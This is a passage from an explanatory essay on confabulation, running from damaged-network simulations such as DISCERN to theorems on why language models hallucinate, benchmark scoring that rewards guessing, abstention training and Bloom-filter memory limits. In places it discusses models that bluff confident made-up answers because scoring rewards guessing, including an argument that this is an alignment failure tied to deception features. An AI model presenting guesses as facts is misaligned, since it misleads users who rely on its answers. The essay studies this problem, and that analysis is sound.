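*Virtual Input Phenomena*, an account by Imagination Engines, the company Thaler founded, describes a related experiment with richer outputs. A network learned to turn three input numbers into patterns with fourfold symmetry. Thaler then held all three inputs at zero and cut up to 30% of the connections. The network mostly produced patterns from its training until 20% of the connections were cut, when it produced a less symmetrical pattern it had never learned. He called this a confabulation and thought such a pattern might be useful, perhaps as a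 road sign or a character in an unknown alphabet.

The order of events makes sense for a network that has learned to turn its internal signals into a few patterns. Light damage changes those signals, but the later connections are still intact and often turn them into another familiar pattern. The first wrong outputs are therefore real memories in the wrong place, as they mostly were in the 16-unit Hopfield network. New combinations appear later, when heavier damage also reaches those later connections.

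Thaler built what he called Creativity Machines on this effect, to collect the kind of accidental combinations that Crick and Mitchison had thought the brain needed to clear away. One network generated patterns while its connections were disturbed, and a second program picked out the useful ones. In later versions the disturbances were temporary, and the second program often adjusted their size to keep the results plausible.

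His experiments show that a damaged network can produce new patterns without new input. They give much weaker support to the claim that damage is a source of invention, because a second program selects which patterns to keep. With a good enough selection program, random patterns would eventually yield something useful too. To show that the damaged network contributes more than randomness, an experiment would have to compare how many useful patterns each source produces.

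Thaler went much further, proposing that near-death experiences are what a dying brain produces as its connections fail, and that a torrent of such experience could seem to last forever. In *The Death Dream and Near-Death Darwinism* he argued that simulations of dying networks made a "virtual afterlife" plausible and offered a model of salvation and damnation. It is reasonable to hypothesize that a failing brain replays familiar content, but the simulations include no measurements from dying people, and an output of 0.73 does not indicate that the network experiences anything.

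One of his arguments against a supernatural explanation is also circular. He reasoned that if near-death experiences came from another world, people should report two sets of them, one otherworldly and one produced by the failing brain, and nobody does. This assumes that failing brains produce such experiences, which is what he needed to prove.

### The network that confessed to a bombing

The best-known of these simulations used a network that produced language. In *Using computational patients to evaluate illness mechanisms in schizophrenia* (2011), Yale psychiatrist Ralph Hoffman, with Grasemann and other colleagues, used DISCERN, a system of linked neural networks that reads, stores and retells simple stories. Risto Miikkulainen, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had designed the system.

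DISCERN learned 28 stories over thousands of repetitions, according to Discover's *Does. Not. Compute*. Half were in the first person, such as "I was a doctor. I worked in New York." The other half were about criminals, and many had nearly the same form, such as "Tony was a gangster. Tony worked in Chicago." To test recall, the researchers gave the network the first part of a story and let it produce the rest.

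They then simulated eight faults that psychiatrists had proposed as causes of schizophrenia. Sambuz's *Neural Network Models of Schizophrenia*, a set of slides about the study, describes how they altered DISCERN to simulate each one.

| Proposed fault | Change to DISCERN |
|---|---|
| Lost connections, especially in working memory | Remove weak connections from the story generator |
| Excessive noise in the cortex | Add random noise to the story generator's units |
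| Underactive working memory | Make the units respond less steeply to input |
| Raised arousal | Make the units easier to activate |
| Distorted word categories | Add noise to the codes for words |
| Overactive word associations | Increase the output of the word-meaning network |
| Associations that spread too far | Blur the output of the word-meaning network |
| Exaggerated learning from errors ("hyperlearning") | Run extra cycles of learning |

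For comparison, 37 people with schizophrenia and 20 healthy people listened to short stories and retold them a week later. In one story, an old man on a bus gives his flowers to a girl and walks into a cemetery. The researchers scored how much each person recalled and counted three kinds of error. Someone might give an action to the wrong character, so that the girl gives the man the flowers. They might use a wrong word, such as "whispering" for "wispy". Or their account might derail into other material, as when one person said the girl put the flowers on a tombstone and then remembered a truck from a different story.

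| Average score | Healthy people | People with schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|
| Story recalled | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Wrong character | 0.023 | 0.086 |
| Wrong word | 0.051 | 0.065 |
| Derailment | 0.011 | 0.122 |

The patients derailed about eleven times as much as the healthy group and confused characters almost four times as much, but they used only slightly more wrong words. A good model of the illness therefore had to mix up stories and characters without using many more wrong words. The patients also differed greatly from one another. The standard deviation of their derailment score was 0.226, nearly twice the average, so the averages describe few patients well.

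Hyperlearning gave the best match, but The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Researchers at U. of Texas and Yale Use Computers to Simulate Schizophrenia* reports that the researchers had thought an excessive loss of connections was the more likely cause. Under hyperlearning, one retelling began with the narrator's hated boss, Joe, then drifted to Joe's fiancée, Mary, and on to "I gave a kiss good-bye to Mary."

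IEEE Spectrum's *Schizophrenic Computer Points to New Theory of Disease* (2011) describes the retelling that made the news, in which DISCERN took a story about a terrorist called Tony, who drove to city hall and set off a bomb, and told it in the first person. Extra learning in the story generator led to mistaken identities such as this one, while extra learning in the memory encoder, which prepares stories for storage, led to derailment.

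More learning can make DISCERN's recall worse. The network learns by comparing its output with the correct one and adjusting its weights to reduce the error. If the adjustments are too strong, a correction that suits one story can disturb others that share the same weights. Stories with the same form are presumably the most vulnerable, since "worked in Chicago" and "worked in New York" differ only in the details that the network has to keep apart. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that exaggerated error signals mix and corrupt stories as they enter long-term storage. UT Austin quotes Uli Grasemann, Miikkulainen's doctoral student, as calling the ability to ignore things "an important mechanism."

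The bombing story is less eerie than the headlines suggested, because DISCERN had no self to insert into a plot. "I" was the word for the main character in half its stories, and replacing "Tony" with "I" is the same kind of mistake as replacing "Tony" with "Mary", which Discover also reports. The result looks like a delusion because readers take "I" to mean what it means when a person uses it. Still, the error's pattern is relevant to the illness. Hoffman suggested in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Virtual insanity* that the hero of a patient's ordinary life story might end up in a much grander narrative in the same way.

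Ruppin's network recalled memories with no cue, and Thaler's received constant inputs that gave no reason to prefer one pattern over another. DISCERN, however, received the opening of a story it had rehearsed thousands of times. The story was not hard for the undamaged network to identify from that opening, so DISCERN's knowledge was not sparse in any of the usual ways. The damage made the right continuation harder to reach, and the network continued with parts of other stories.

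### Different faults, similar symptoms

A model that reproduces a symptom shows that a certain fault could cause it, but other faults might do so equally well. In Hoffman's own work, different faults best explained hearing voices and telling confused stories. The review *Hallucinations* describes his earlier network, which simulated speech perception. When he removed too many connections from its working memory, it detected speech that was not there. The version that best matched patients who hear voices combined this loss of connections with reduced activity of dopamine, a signalling chemical in the brain. The hyperlearning theory, by contrast, depends on an excess of dopamine.

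In Ruppin and colleagues' model, the network tends to stay in its dominant memory once it gets there. *Excessive Attractor Instability Accounts for Semantic Priming in Schizophrenia* presents a newer model in which attractors are too unstable, so the network jumps from one to another without control. It uses this instability to explain a different symptom, patients' unusual responses to related words. Schizophrenia might involve both faults, at different stages or in different parts of the brain, but neither simulation can establish that.

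Hoffman told IEEE Spectrum that a model with enough adjustable settings can be made to do almost anything, though he found the hyperlearning result more convincing because nobody had planned it. In Live Science's *Schizophrenic Simulation*, Grasemann said, "You can't really prove anything with a computer model like this." Both men said that proof would have to come from experiments or from patients.

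The simulations provide even less evidence about healthy brains, because the researchers chose the faults to imitate illness or injury. A healthy person can misremember a story without weak input, broken connections or excessive learning.

Applying the results to language models requires similar care. A language model also combines outside evidence, its prompt, with what its weights have stored, but these experiments measured that balance only in small networks built for other tasks. Those networks also worked until they were deprived of input, damaged or overtrained, whereas a language model can invent a stranger's biography even when its input is intact and its training is complete.

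## Facts seen once: why a language model guesses

In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from China, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. They told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but all were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use Kalai's birthday to introduce a statistical explanation of invented answers that applies to networks that have not been damaged or deprived of input. They argue that pretraining leaves a model with a tendency to make up facts such as birthdays, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward it for guessing.

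### Facts without a pattern

Some facts follow from rules. A model that has learned arithmetic can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 even if that comparison never appeared in its training text. Other facts, such as a person's birthday, don't follow from any rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* came out. A model can learn that the answer is 1977 only from text that states it. Kalai and Vempala (2023) call such facts arbitrary in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

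"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were so good. Predicting the words in such sentences is useful, as when a phone keyboard suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". People do write about their lunches, so a model that predicts text well has to give sentences of this form a fair amount of probability. When the same model generates text, it produces them about as often as people do, but almost all the ones it makes up are false.

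### Estimating what the text has missed

How many of these sentences are false depends on how many facts the training text left out. Nobody can count those directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their number from the facts that are present, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Turing's method estimates the chance that the next observation will be new as the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once.

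Suppose a training text mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people, 200 of them once each and the other 800 six times each. The 200 birthdays mentioned once, called singletons, account for 4% of the 5,000 mentions. According to the Good–Turing estimate, the next birthday mentioned in text of this kind has about a 4% chance of belonging to someone new.

The reason is that if we remove one of the 5,000 mentions at random, there is a 4% chance that it was a singleton. In that case, a model trained on the remaining 4,999 would have no data on that birthday.

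The estimate is based on the share of mentions, not the share of people. The 200 singletons are 20% of the 1,000 people but at most about 11% of the mentions, because each of the other 800 birthdays must appear at least twice. Most queries would also concern those 800 if people ask about the same names that they write about. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which 20% of birthday facts appear once and the model errs on at least 20%. An estimate of 20% would require 200 singletons among 1,000 mentions.

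Suppose a model is trained on the 5,000 mentions until it predicts such text well. If it is calibrated, it gives unfamiliar birthdays a total probability of about 4%, matching how often they turn up. But the training text doesn't contain these people's birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person. So when the model generates birthday statements, nearly all of that 4% is false. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model's rate of false statements is at least roughly the singleton share, even if every sentence in its training text is true.

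The singletons matter because they indicate how many other people are missing from the text. Similarly, a birdwatcher whose list is full of species seen only once can expect to add more. The singletons need not cause errors themselves, since a model with a perfect memory would get all 1,000 birthdays right.

Kalai and Vempala considered only models that write without a prompt. The 2025 paper extends the result to questions, and to training text that contains "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

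*err* ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *err* is the model's error rate, *sr* is the singleton share, and *N* is the number of training examples. |*E*| is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is.

With *N* = 5,000, the third term is about 1.2, which is higher than any possible error rate, so the theorem guarantees nothing about an example this small. In a text with the same proportions but a billion mentions, that term shrinks to 0.005, and the guaranteed minimum is 2.9% minus *δ*. The paper describes a calibrated model that comes close to this limit. It memorises every birthday in the text and guesses evenly among the dates for everyone else, so its error rate here would be about 4%.

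The 2023 version had much larger corrections. Its simplest form subtracts 300 times the ratio of true claims to false ones. For birthdays, that is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which would cancel out a singleton share of 4%. *Innovation* (2026) identifies a related weakness, that one form of the 2023 bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough compared with the number of unseen claims. The result is more useful for explaining which facts are at risk than for predicting a particular model's error rate. Country capitals appear so often that their singleton share is practically zero, and models rarely get them wrong. If half of all posts about lunch describe a meal that nobody else mentions, about half of a calibrated model's claims about lunch will be false.

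### Writing is harder than judging

Kalai and colleagues derive the singleton result from a more general one that relates writing true statements to recognising them. They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid, in which the task is to mark statements as valid or invalid. Half of the statements are valid and come from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible false statements picked at random.

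Any language model can take this test without further training, because it already gives every statement a probability. The rule is to mark a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. For any language model, and any source of text without errors, the theorem is

*err* ≥ 2 · *err*ᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

- *err* is the share of the model's own output that is false.
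- *err*ᵢᵢᵥ is the share of items it marks wrongly in the Is-It-Valid test.
- |*V*| is the number of valid statements, which include "I don't know", and |*E*| is the number of plausible false ones.
- *δ* compares two shares, the share of the model's output that it rates above 1/|*E*| and the share of real text that it rates above 1/|*E*|. It is the size of the difference between them.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a model can make in the test. The first is marking a false statement valid. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model gives a statement it wrongly marks valid a probability above 1/|*E*|. That statement therefore contributes at least twice as much to the model's false output as to its test errors.

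The other mistake is to mark a valid statement invalid because the model rates it too low. Suppose such statements make up 10% of real text, and so 5% of the test, since only half the test is real text. If *δ* is zero, statements rated this low also make up 10% of the model's output. Few of them can be valid, because there are at most |*V*| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest of the 10% is false. The false share of the output is therefore again at least twice the test error, less the corrections |*V*|/|*E*| and *δ*.

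For example, suppose the question is one person's birthday, real text always gives the true date, and "I don't know" would also be a valid reply. Then |*V*| = 2, |*E*| = 364, and the threshold is 1/364.

| What the model does | *err*ᵢᵢᵥ | *δ* | Guaranteed minimum error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true date | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates | 0.5 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
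| Always gives the same wrong date | 0.501 | 1 | none | 1 |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | none | 0 |

The theorem gives a meaningful guarantee only for a calibrated model that lacks the fact, as in the second row. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, which suggests that it is roughly this kind of model and spreads its probability over many days. The model in the third row is wrong every time, but it is so badly calibrated that the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

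Pretraining tends to make *δ* small because it adjusts the model to lower its average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real text. Suppose statements that a model rates above the threshold make up 70% of its output but only 60% of real text. Scaling the probabilities of all these statements down a little, and the others up, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the rate at which the loss changes under this rescaling is exactly *δ*. So if *δ* is not zero, a simple adjustment would still improve the model's predictions, and a large model can usually learn it.

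Measurements of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, fit this account. On a multiple-choice exam, it was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training. This measure of calibration differs from *δ*, though, and the theorem does not depend on multiple choice. Miao and Kearns tested the account more directly by studying singletons, calibration and false statements together. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report that these experiments largely support the predicted relationship.

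The general theorem also covers errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. Its training text contained plenty of information about spelling, but the model receives words as tokens such as "D", "EEP" and "SEE", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one. Only the invented birthday is clearly a confabulation, but the Is-It-Valid test treats it and the miscount alike, since a model that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will produce wrong ones, whatever the reason.

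### A model that never errs

Language models don't have to hallucinate, despite the "must" in the title of the 2023 paper, and the paper's own introduction warns against reading it that way. The last row of the table is a language model that makes no errors. A program that has a list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, also makes none. Neither predicts ordinary text well, so neither is calibrated in the sense the theorem requires. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors of this kind are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

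The theorem's bound holds no matter how many examples of "I don't know" the training text contains. When somebody writes that they don't know a woman's birthday, they report a gap in their own knowledge. A model that learns to predict such text will abstain about as often as writers do. The training doesn't teach it to abstain more often about people missing from its training text, since the writers who mention those people usually know the date.

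Post-training can break this link because it doesn't have to teach the model to reproduce the patterns of ordinary text. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala said that developers could in principle use it to eliminate hallucinations. DeepSeek-V3 guessed the birthdays after post-training, so the theorem alone does not explain its answers.

### Exams that reward a guess

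Developers choose between versions of a model largely by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". For example, guessing someone's birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average.

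Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, another language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that does not help with the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a made-up answer may still score higher than admitting ignorance.

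Two OpenAI models show what this does to a ranking. The 2026 paper compares them on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average score, no penalty | Average score, 1 point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.21 | −0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.16 | −0.05 |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting a point for each error puts GPT-5-mini ahead. The difference in accuracy does not mean that o4-mini knows more, because when the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got slightly more right, 21.8% against 20.2%.

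The proposed remedy is an old one from school exams. A test can subtract points for errors, and the size of the penalty determines how confident a candidate should be before answering. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *L* points. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is zero when *p* equals *L*/(1 + *L*). To make *t* the break-even confidence, the examiner therefore sets the penalty at *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

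| Confidence needed, *t* | Penalty for an error, *L* | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | +0.5 |

An answer held at 60% confidence is thus worth giving in an ordinary benchmark and worth withholding when *t* is 0.75. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, a slip that the formula corrects.)

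Penalties for wrong answers are not new in research on hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question. They point out that some errors do more harm than others, contrasting a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. A model can't adjust to an unstated penalty. If each question states it, one model can do well at every penalty level by guessing when the penalty is low and abstaining when it is high. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt this rule, since adding a separate hallucination test has little effect if the other benchmarks still reward guessing.

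### What happened when researchers changed the scoring

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested stated rules on four leading models of the time, with and without a simple check to reduce errors. For the check, the model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. When the rule was to guess regardless, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

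| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers for all four models. But on an ordinary benchmark it would have lowered each model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted to top the leaderboard would have left it out. When the rule was stated, the check helped every model at every penalty.

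Stating the rule had some effect even without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 if the question did not mention the penalty and 0.18 if it did. The models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than a program that always answered "I don't know" would have done. Either the models overestimated their chances of being right, or they did not act on their estimates.

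Other researchers have built the penalty into training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) presents Reinforced Hesitation, which rewards right answers, penalizes errors, and neither rewards nor penalizes abstention. It trains a separate model for each size of penalty. The TruthRL method always uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. A model trained with a fixed penalty has only one level of caution, so users who need a different level must switch models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore trains a single model to follow the threshold given in each question. The method largely preserved the model's general abilities, and its calibration was competitive with that of other methods.

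*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining instead. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. But the reward has to be well chosen. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) notes that models trained to abstain may refuse questions they could have answered, or still answer when their confidence is low. A Hopfield network with a high threshold has the first fault. To address these faults, the paper samples several answers from the model, estimates a separate confidence for each, and rewards the model when it calls an answer "sure" or "unsure" in line with that estimate. This method beat the alternatives in most comparisons.

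For users who cannot retrain a model, *I-CALM* (2026) puts the payoffs in the prompt.

Changing how answers are scored changes models' behaviour, at least in experiments, but there is little evidence that leaderboards have adopted such scoring. Kalai and colleagues did most of their benchmark survey in June 2025. The only shift they mention is in Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error.

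### Would anyone want a model that abstains?

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, doubts that companies will follow this advice. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports Xing's argument that users would soon abandon a ChatGPT that admitted ignorance in even 30% of its replies. Measuring uncertainty would also take more computing power, and the check in the 2026 experiment runs the model three times for each question. The prediction about users is harder to assess, because how often a cautious model abstains depends on what people ask and on the threshold. A company could set a low threshold for trivia and a high one for medical doses. GPT-5-mini shows that a company will release a model that abstains on most of a hard test, but not that users like it.

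Abbott makes a more basic complaint in *Why language models hallucinate*. He argues that developers train language models to produce fluent text, so nobody should expect them to tell valid statements from invalid ones, and it makes no sense to penalise them for failing. As a description of pretraining, this is close to what the theorem assumes. The Is-It-Valid test uses only the probabilities that any language model has, so it works even if nobody trained the model to judge validity. But developers already use post-training for goals other than fluency, such as following instructions and refusing dangerous requests, and the experiments with penalties show that it can also teach models to abstain.

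Kalai and colleagues concede that telling a model how confident to be makes a benchmark less like ordinary use, because users seldom do this. They also concede that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out hedged answers and requests for clarification. For example, when they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each invented a different expansion, though a helpful person might have asked where the letters came from. Online search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds nothing, a guess still scores better than "I don't know".

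Their explanation of why guessing persists is also less certain than the theorem. They prove that guessing is the best strategy for maximizing accuracy, but they do not show how strongly accuracy scores shaped DeepSeek-V3 or any other particular model. Developers can evidently resist the incentive, since GPT-5-mini left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered even though it came from an industry with the same leaderboards.

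### "Shameless guesses"

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) uses the comparison with exams to argue against the word "hallucination". At school he guessed on multiple-choice questions. But he never wrote "John Smith" for a test question about who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona from Mexico, even though a common name has a tiny chance of being right, because the embarrassment would have outweighed the fraction of a point. A language model feels no embarrassment, and over trillions of tokens of training even absurd guesses are sometimes rewarded. Alexander thinks people should ask why models ever stop guessing, and he answers that companies train most of the guessing out of them.

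Alexander wants to replace the word "hallucination" because it suggests a mind with bizarre failures unlike our own. Some people conclude from those failures that a model is only a blind pattern-matcher. A student who bluffs through an essay on the cotton gin understands how grading works, and Alexander thinks the models similarly understand how they are scored. He considers their guessing a failure of alignment, meaning that training rewarded something other than what the developers wanted.

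This describes a candidate facing a right-or-wrong exam well, but it is less accurate about pretraining, where Alexander says that wrong guesses go unpunished. A model's loss in pretraining depends on how much probability it gave to the real next token. If the text reads "my friend Mr." and the next word is "Okafor", a model that was nearly certain of "Smith" incurs a large loss. The model does best on average by giving each surname a probability that matches how often it appears in that context. Pretraining therefore rewards calibrated uncertainty, as the argument about *δ* requires. The problem arises when the model generates text, because it has to pick one surname, and the sentence it writes doesn't show how likely that surname was.

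Alexander argues that models know they are guessing, because features associated with deception become active when they hallucinate. He planned to call the invented answers lies until friends talked him out of it, since a model that offers "John Smith" has no better answer to hide. That objection also weakens his evidence. If the model is giving its best guess, the activity may reflect low confidence or a resemblance to fiction, and it needn't mean that the model knows it is guessing, as a bluffing student does. Kopelman's patient C also gave answers he had no basis for, and he wasn't bluffing. A model's invented answer is a confabulation whether or not anything in the model represents it as a guess.

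Shamelessness also doesn't explain why a model leaves some questions blank and answers others. Companies may well reward models for abstaining, but if GPT-5-mini had abstained at random, it could not have cut its errors so much while losing so little accuracy. Some signal inside the model must separate the questions it can probably answer from the rest.

Models also make up answers about things they had many chances to learn. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles from three universities, including the right one, Carnegie Mellon. None had the right title or the right year, 2001. Publication titles appear on scholars' home pages, in their CVs and in other scholars' reference lists, so they should seldom occur only once in the training data. Yet invented references are among the most notorious errors of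 language models. The researchers suspect that the cause is the network itself, which stores titles less reliably than a plain database built from the same text.

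## Rare facts in a limited memory: why more questions bring more false answers

A program that looks up questions in a list and replies "I don't know" to everything else never makes an error, but the list takes up memory. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, calculate how much memory a model needs for such a list and what happens if it has less. Like Kalai and colleagues, they show that errors arise even from training data without mistakes. They assume a closed world, in which the model has seen every true fact and every other claim is false. Even then, a model short of memory accepts false claims because it can't keep an exact record of what it has seen.

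Guo and Li treat factual knowledge as a membership test. They start from a set of plausible claims, such as every pairing of a person with a date. A few, scattered at random, are facts. The model is trained on the facts and then scores any claim from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be one of them. Since the facts follow no pattern, the model can get the scores right only by memorizing them.

### Bloom filters

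Computer scientists have studied this kind of test since at least 1970, when Burton Bloom described a compact way to store a set of items. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. Fixed formulas called hash functions assign each item a few random-looking positions in the row. To store an item, the filter sets the bits at that item's positions to 1. To check an item, it reads the bits at the same positions. If any of them is 0, the item was never stored, and if they are all 1, the filter accepts it.

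A filter with 12 bits and two positions per item can hold the three addresses from the toy network at the start. Storing them sets bits 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11.

| Claim | Positions | Bits there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna lives in Oslo | 2, 7 | 1, 1 | Accepted, correct |
| Bjørn lives in Bergen | 4, 9 | 1, 1 | Accepted, correct |
| Carl lives in Bergen | 7, 11 | 1, 1 | Accepted, correct |
| Dina lives in Oslo, never stored | 3, 9 | 0, 1 | Rejected |
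| Dina lives in Bergen, never stored | 4, 11 | 1, 1 | Accepted, with no basis |

Bjørn's address set bit 4 and Carl's set bit 11, so together they make the filter accept a claim about Dina. Unlike a Hopfield network, which loses its memories when overloaded, a Bloom filter never rejects an item it has stored. As it becomes overloaded, it eventually accepts everything else as well.

The filter saves memory because it doesn't store the items. For a false-positive rate of 1%, it needs about 9.6 bits per item, whether the item is a short word or a long web address. Google's Chrome browser once used a Bloom filter to spot malicious web addresses. If an address matched the filter, Chrome ran a full check before warning the user, but a language model that answers from memory has no such check.

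### The price of a fact

Guo and Li's main theorem applies to any kind of memory, including Bloom filters and neural networks. It compares *P*, the distribution of scores that the model gives to facts, with *Q*, the distribution of scores it gives to non-facts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far *P* departs from *Q*:

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σₓ *P*(*x*) log₂(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

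The sum runs over all possible scores *x*. The divergence is zero if facts and non-facts get the same scores equally often, and large if facts get scores that non-facts rarely get. In the theorem's limit, where facts make up a vanishing share of plausible claims, the memory needed per fact, in bits, is the smallest KL(*P*‖*Q*) consistent with the permitted error rates. No design can use less memory, and some come arbitrarily close to this minimum.

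Suppose the model gives only the scores 1 (accept) and 0 (reject). It accepts every fact, so *P*(1) = 1. It also accepts a share *ε* of non-facts, so *Q*(1) = *ε*. Facts never get a score of 0, so that score adds nothing to the sum, which leaves

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = 1 × log₂(1/*ε*) = log₂(1/*ε*)

A false-positive rate of 1% therefore requires at least 6.6 bits per fact, and a Bloom filter uses 44% more than that. Each extra bit per fact halves the lowest possible rate. Computer scientists had proved this special case by 1978, and Guo and Li extend it to scores between 0 and 1 and to memories that sometimes lose facts.

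A counting argument shows why the memory can't use fewer bits. Suppose there are 1,000 facts among a billion plausible claims, and the false-positive rate is 1 in 1,024. Each possible state of the memory determines which claims the model accepts, about 1/1,024 of the total. The chance that 1,000 random facts are all among the accepted claims is about (1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The memory therefore needs at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states to have a suitable one for every possible set of facts. That takes 10,000 bits, or 10 bits per fact.

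### A thousand facts among a billion claims

In the same example, a low false-positive rate gives little protection when facts are rare. The last column of the table is for someone who asks only about non-facts.

| Memory per fact | False-positive rate | False claims accepted | True share of accepted claims | Chance of at least one false acceptance in 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 1 in 32 | 31 million | 0.003% | nearly 100% |
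| 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 977,000 | 0.1% | 62% |
| 15 bits | 1 in 32,768 | 30,500 | 3% | 3% |
| 20 bits | 1 in 1,048,576 | 950 | 51% | 0.1% |

With 10 bits per fact, the model classifies more than 99.9% of all claims correctly. But it accepts about 977,000 false claims along with the 1,000 true ones, so only about one accepted claim in a thousand is true.

If each question has an independent chance *ε* of a false acceptance, the chance of at least one in *m* questions is

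1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵐ

At 10 bits per fact, the chance that the model accepts at least one false claim is 9% after 100 questions, 62% after 1,000 and more than 99.9% after 10,000. The chance rises because each question may hit one of the false claims that the model already accepts, while the error rate per question stays the same.

A single question can also test many claims at once. When asked for a stranger's birthday, the model has to reject 365 dates. If it wrongly accepts 1 in 1,024 false claims, there is a 30% chance that it accepts at least one of those dates. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 15 bits per fact.

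A perfect record would take 21.4 bits per fact in this example. If the billion claims pair 2.7 million people with 365 dates, about 8.5 of those bits specify the date. The other 12.9 identify the 1,000 people whose dates are stored, so most of the memory is used to determine when to abstain. The memory needed is large but finite in a finite universe of claims, and it grows by about 3.3 bits per fact for every tenfold increase in the universe's size. This is why Guo and Li find that eliminating false positives takes unlimited memory in their limiting case.

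These figures are an illustration and do not predict the error rate of any chatbot. People ask about famous people far more often than about strangers, so their questions aren't an even sample of all plausible claims. Their questions aren't independent either. If a thousand users ask about the same false claim, a fixed memory accepts it every time or never. A neural network may also be more likely to accept false claims that resemble facts it has stored. A Bloom filter avoids this because the positions it uses are random.

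### Why false claims get the same confidence as facts

Guo and Li prove that confidence scores do not solve this problem for a model that makes the best use of its memory, if log-loss is the measure of error. Users cannot rely on such a model to give its doubtful claims middling scores, which they could then ignore by setting a threshold. Log-loss is −ln *x* when the model gives a fact the score *x*, and −ln(1 − *x*) when it gives that score to a non-fact. It therefore penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss for a non-fact is 0.69 at a score of 0.5 and 6.9 at a score of 0.999.

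With *R* bits of memory per fact, the scores that minimise the loss follow a simple pattern:
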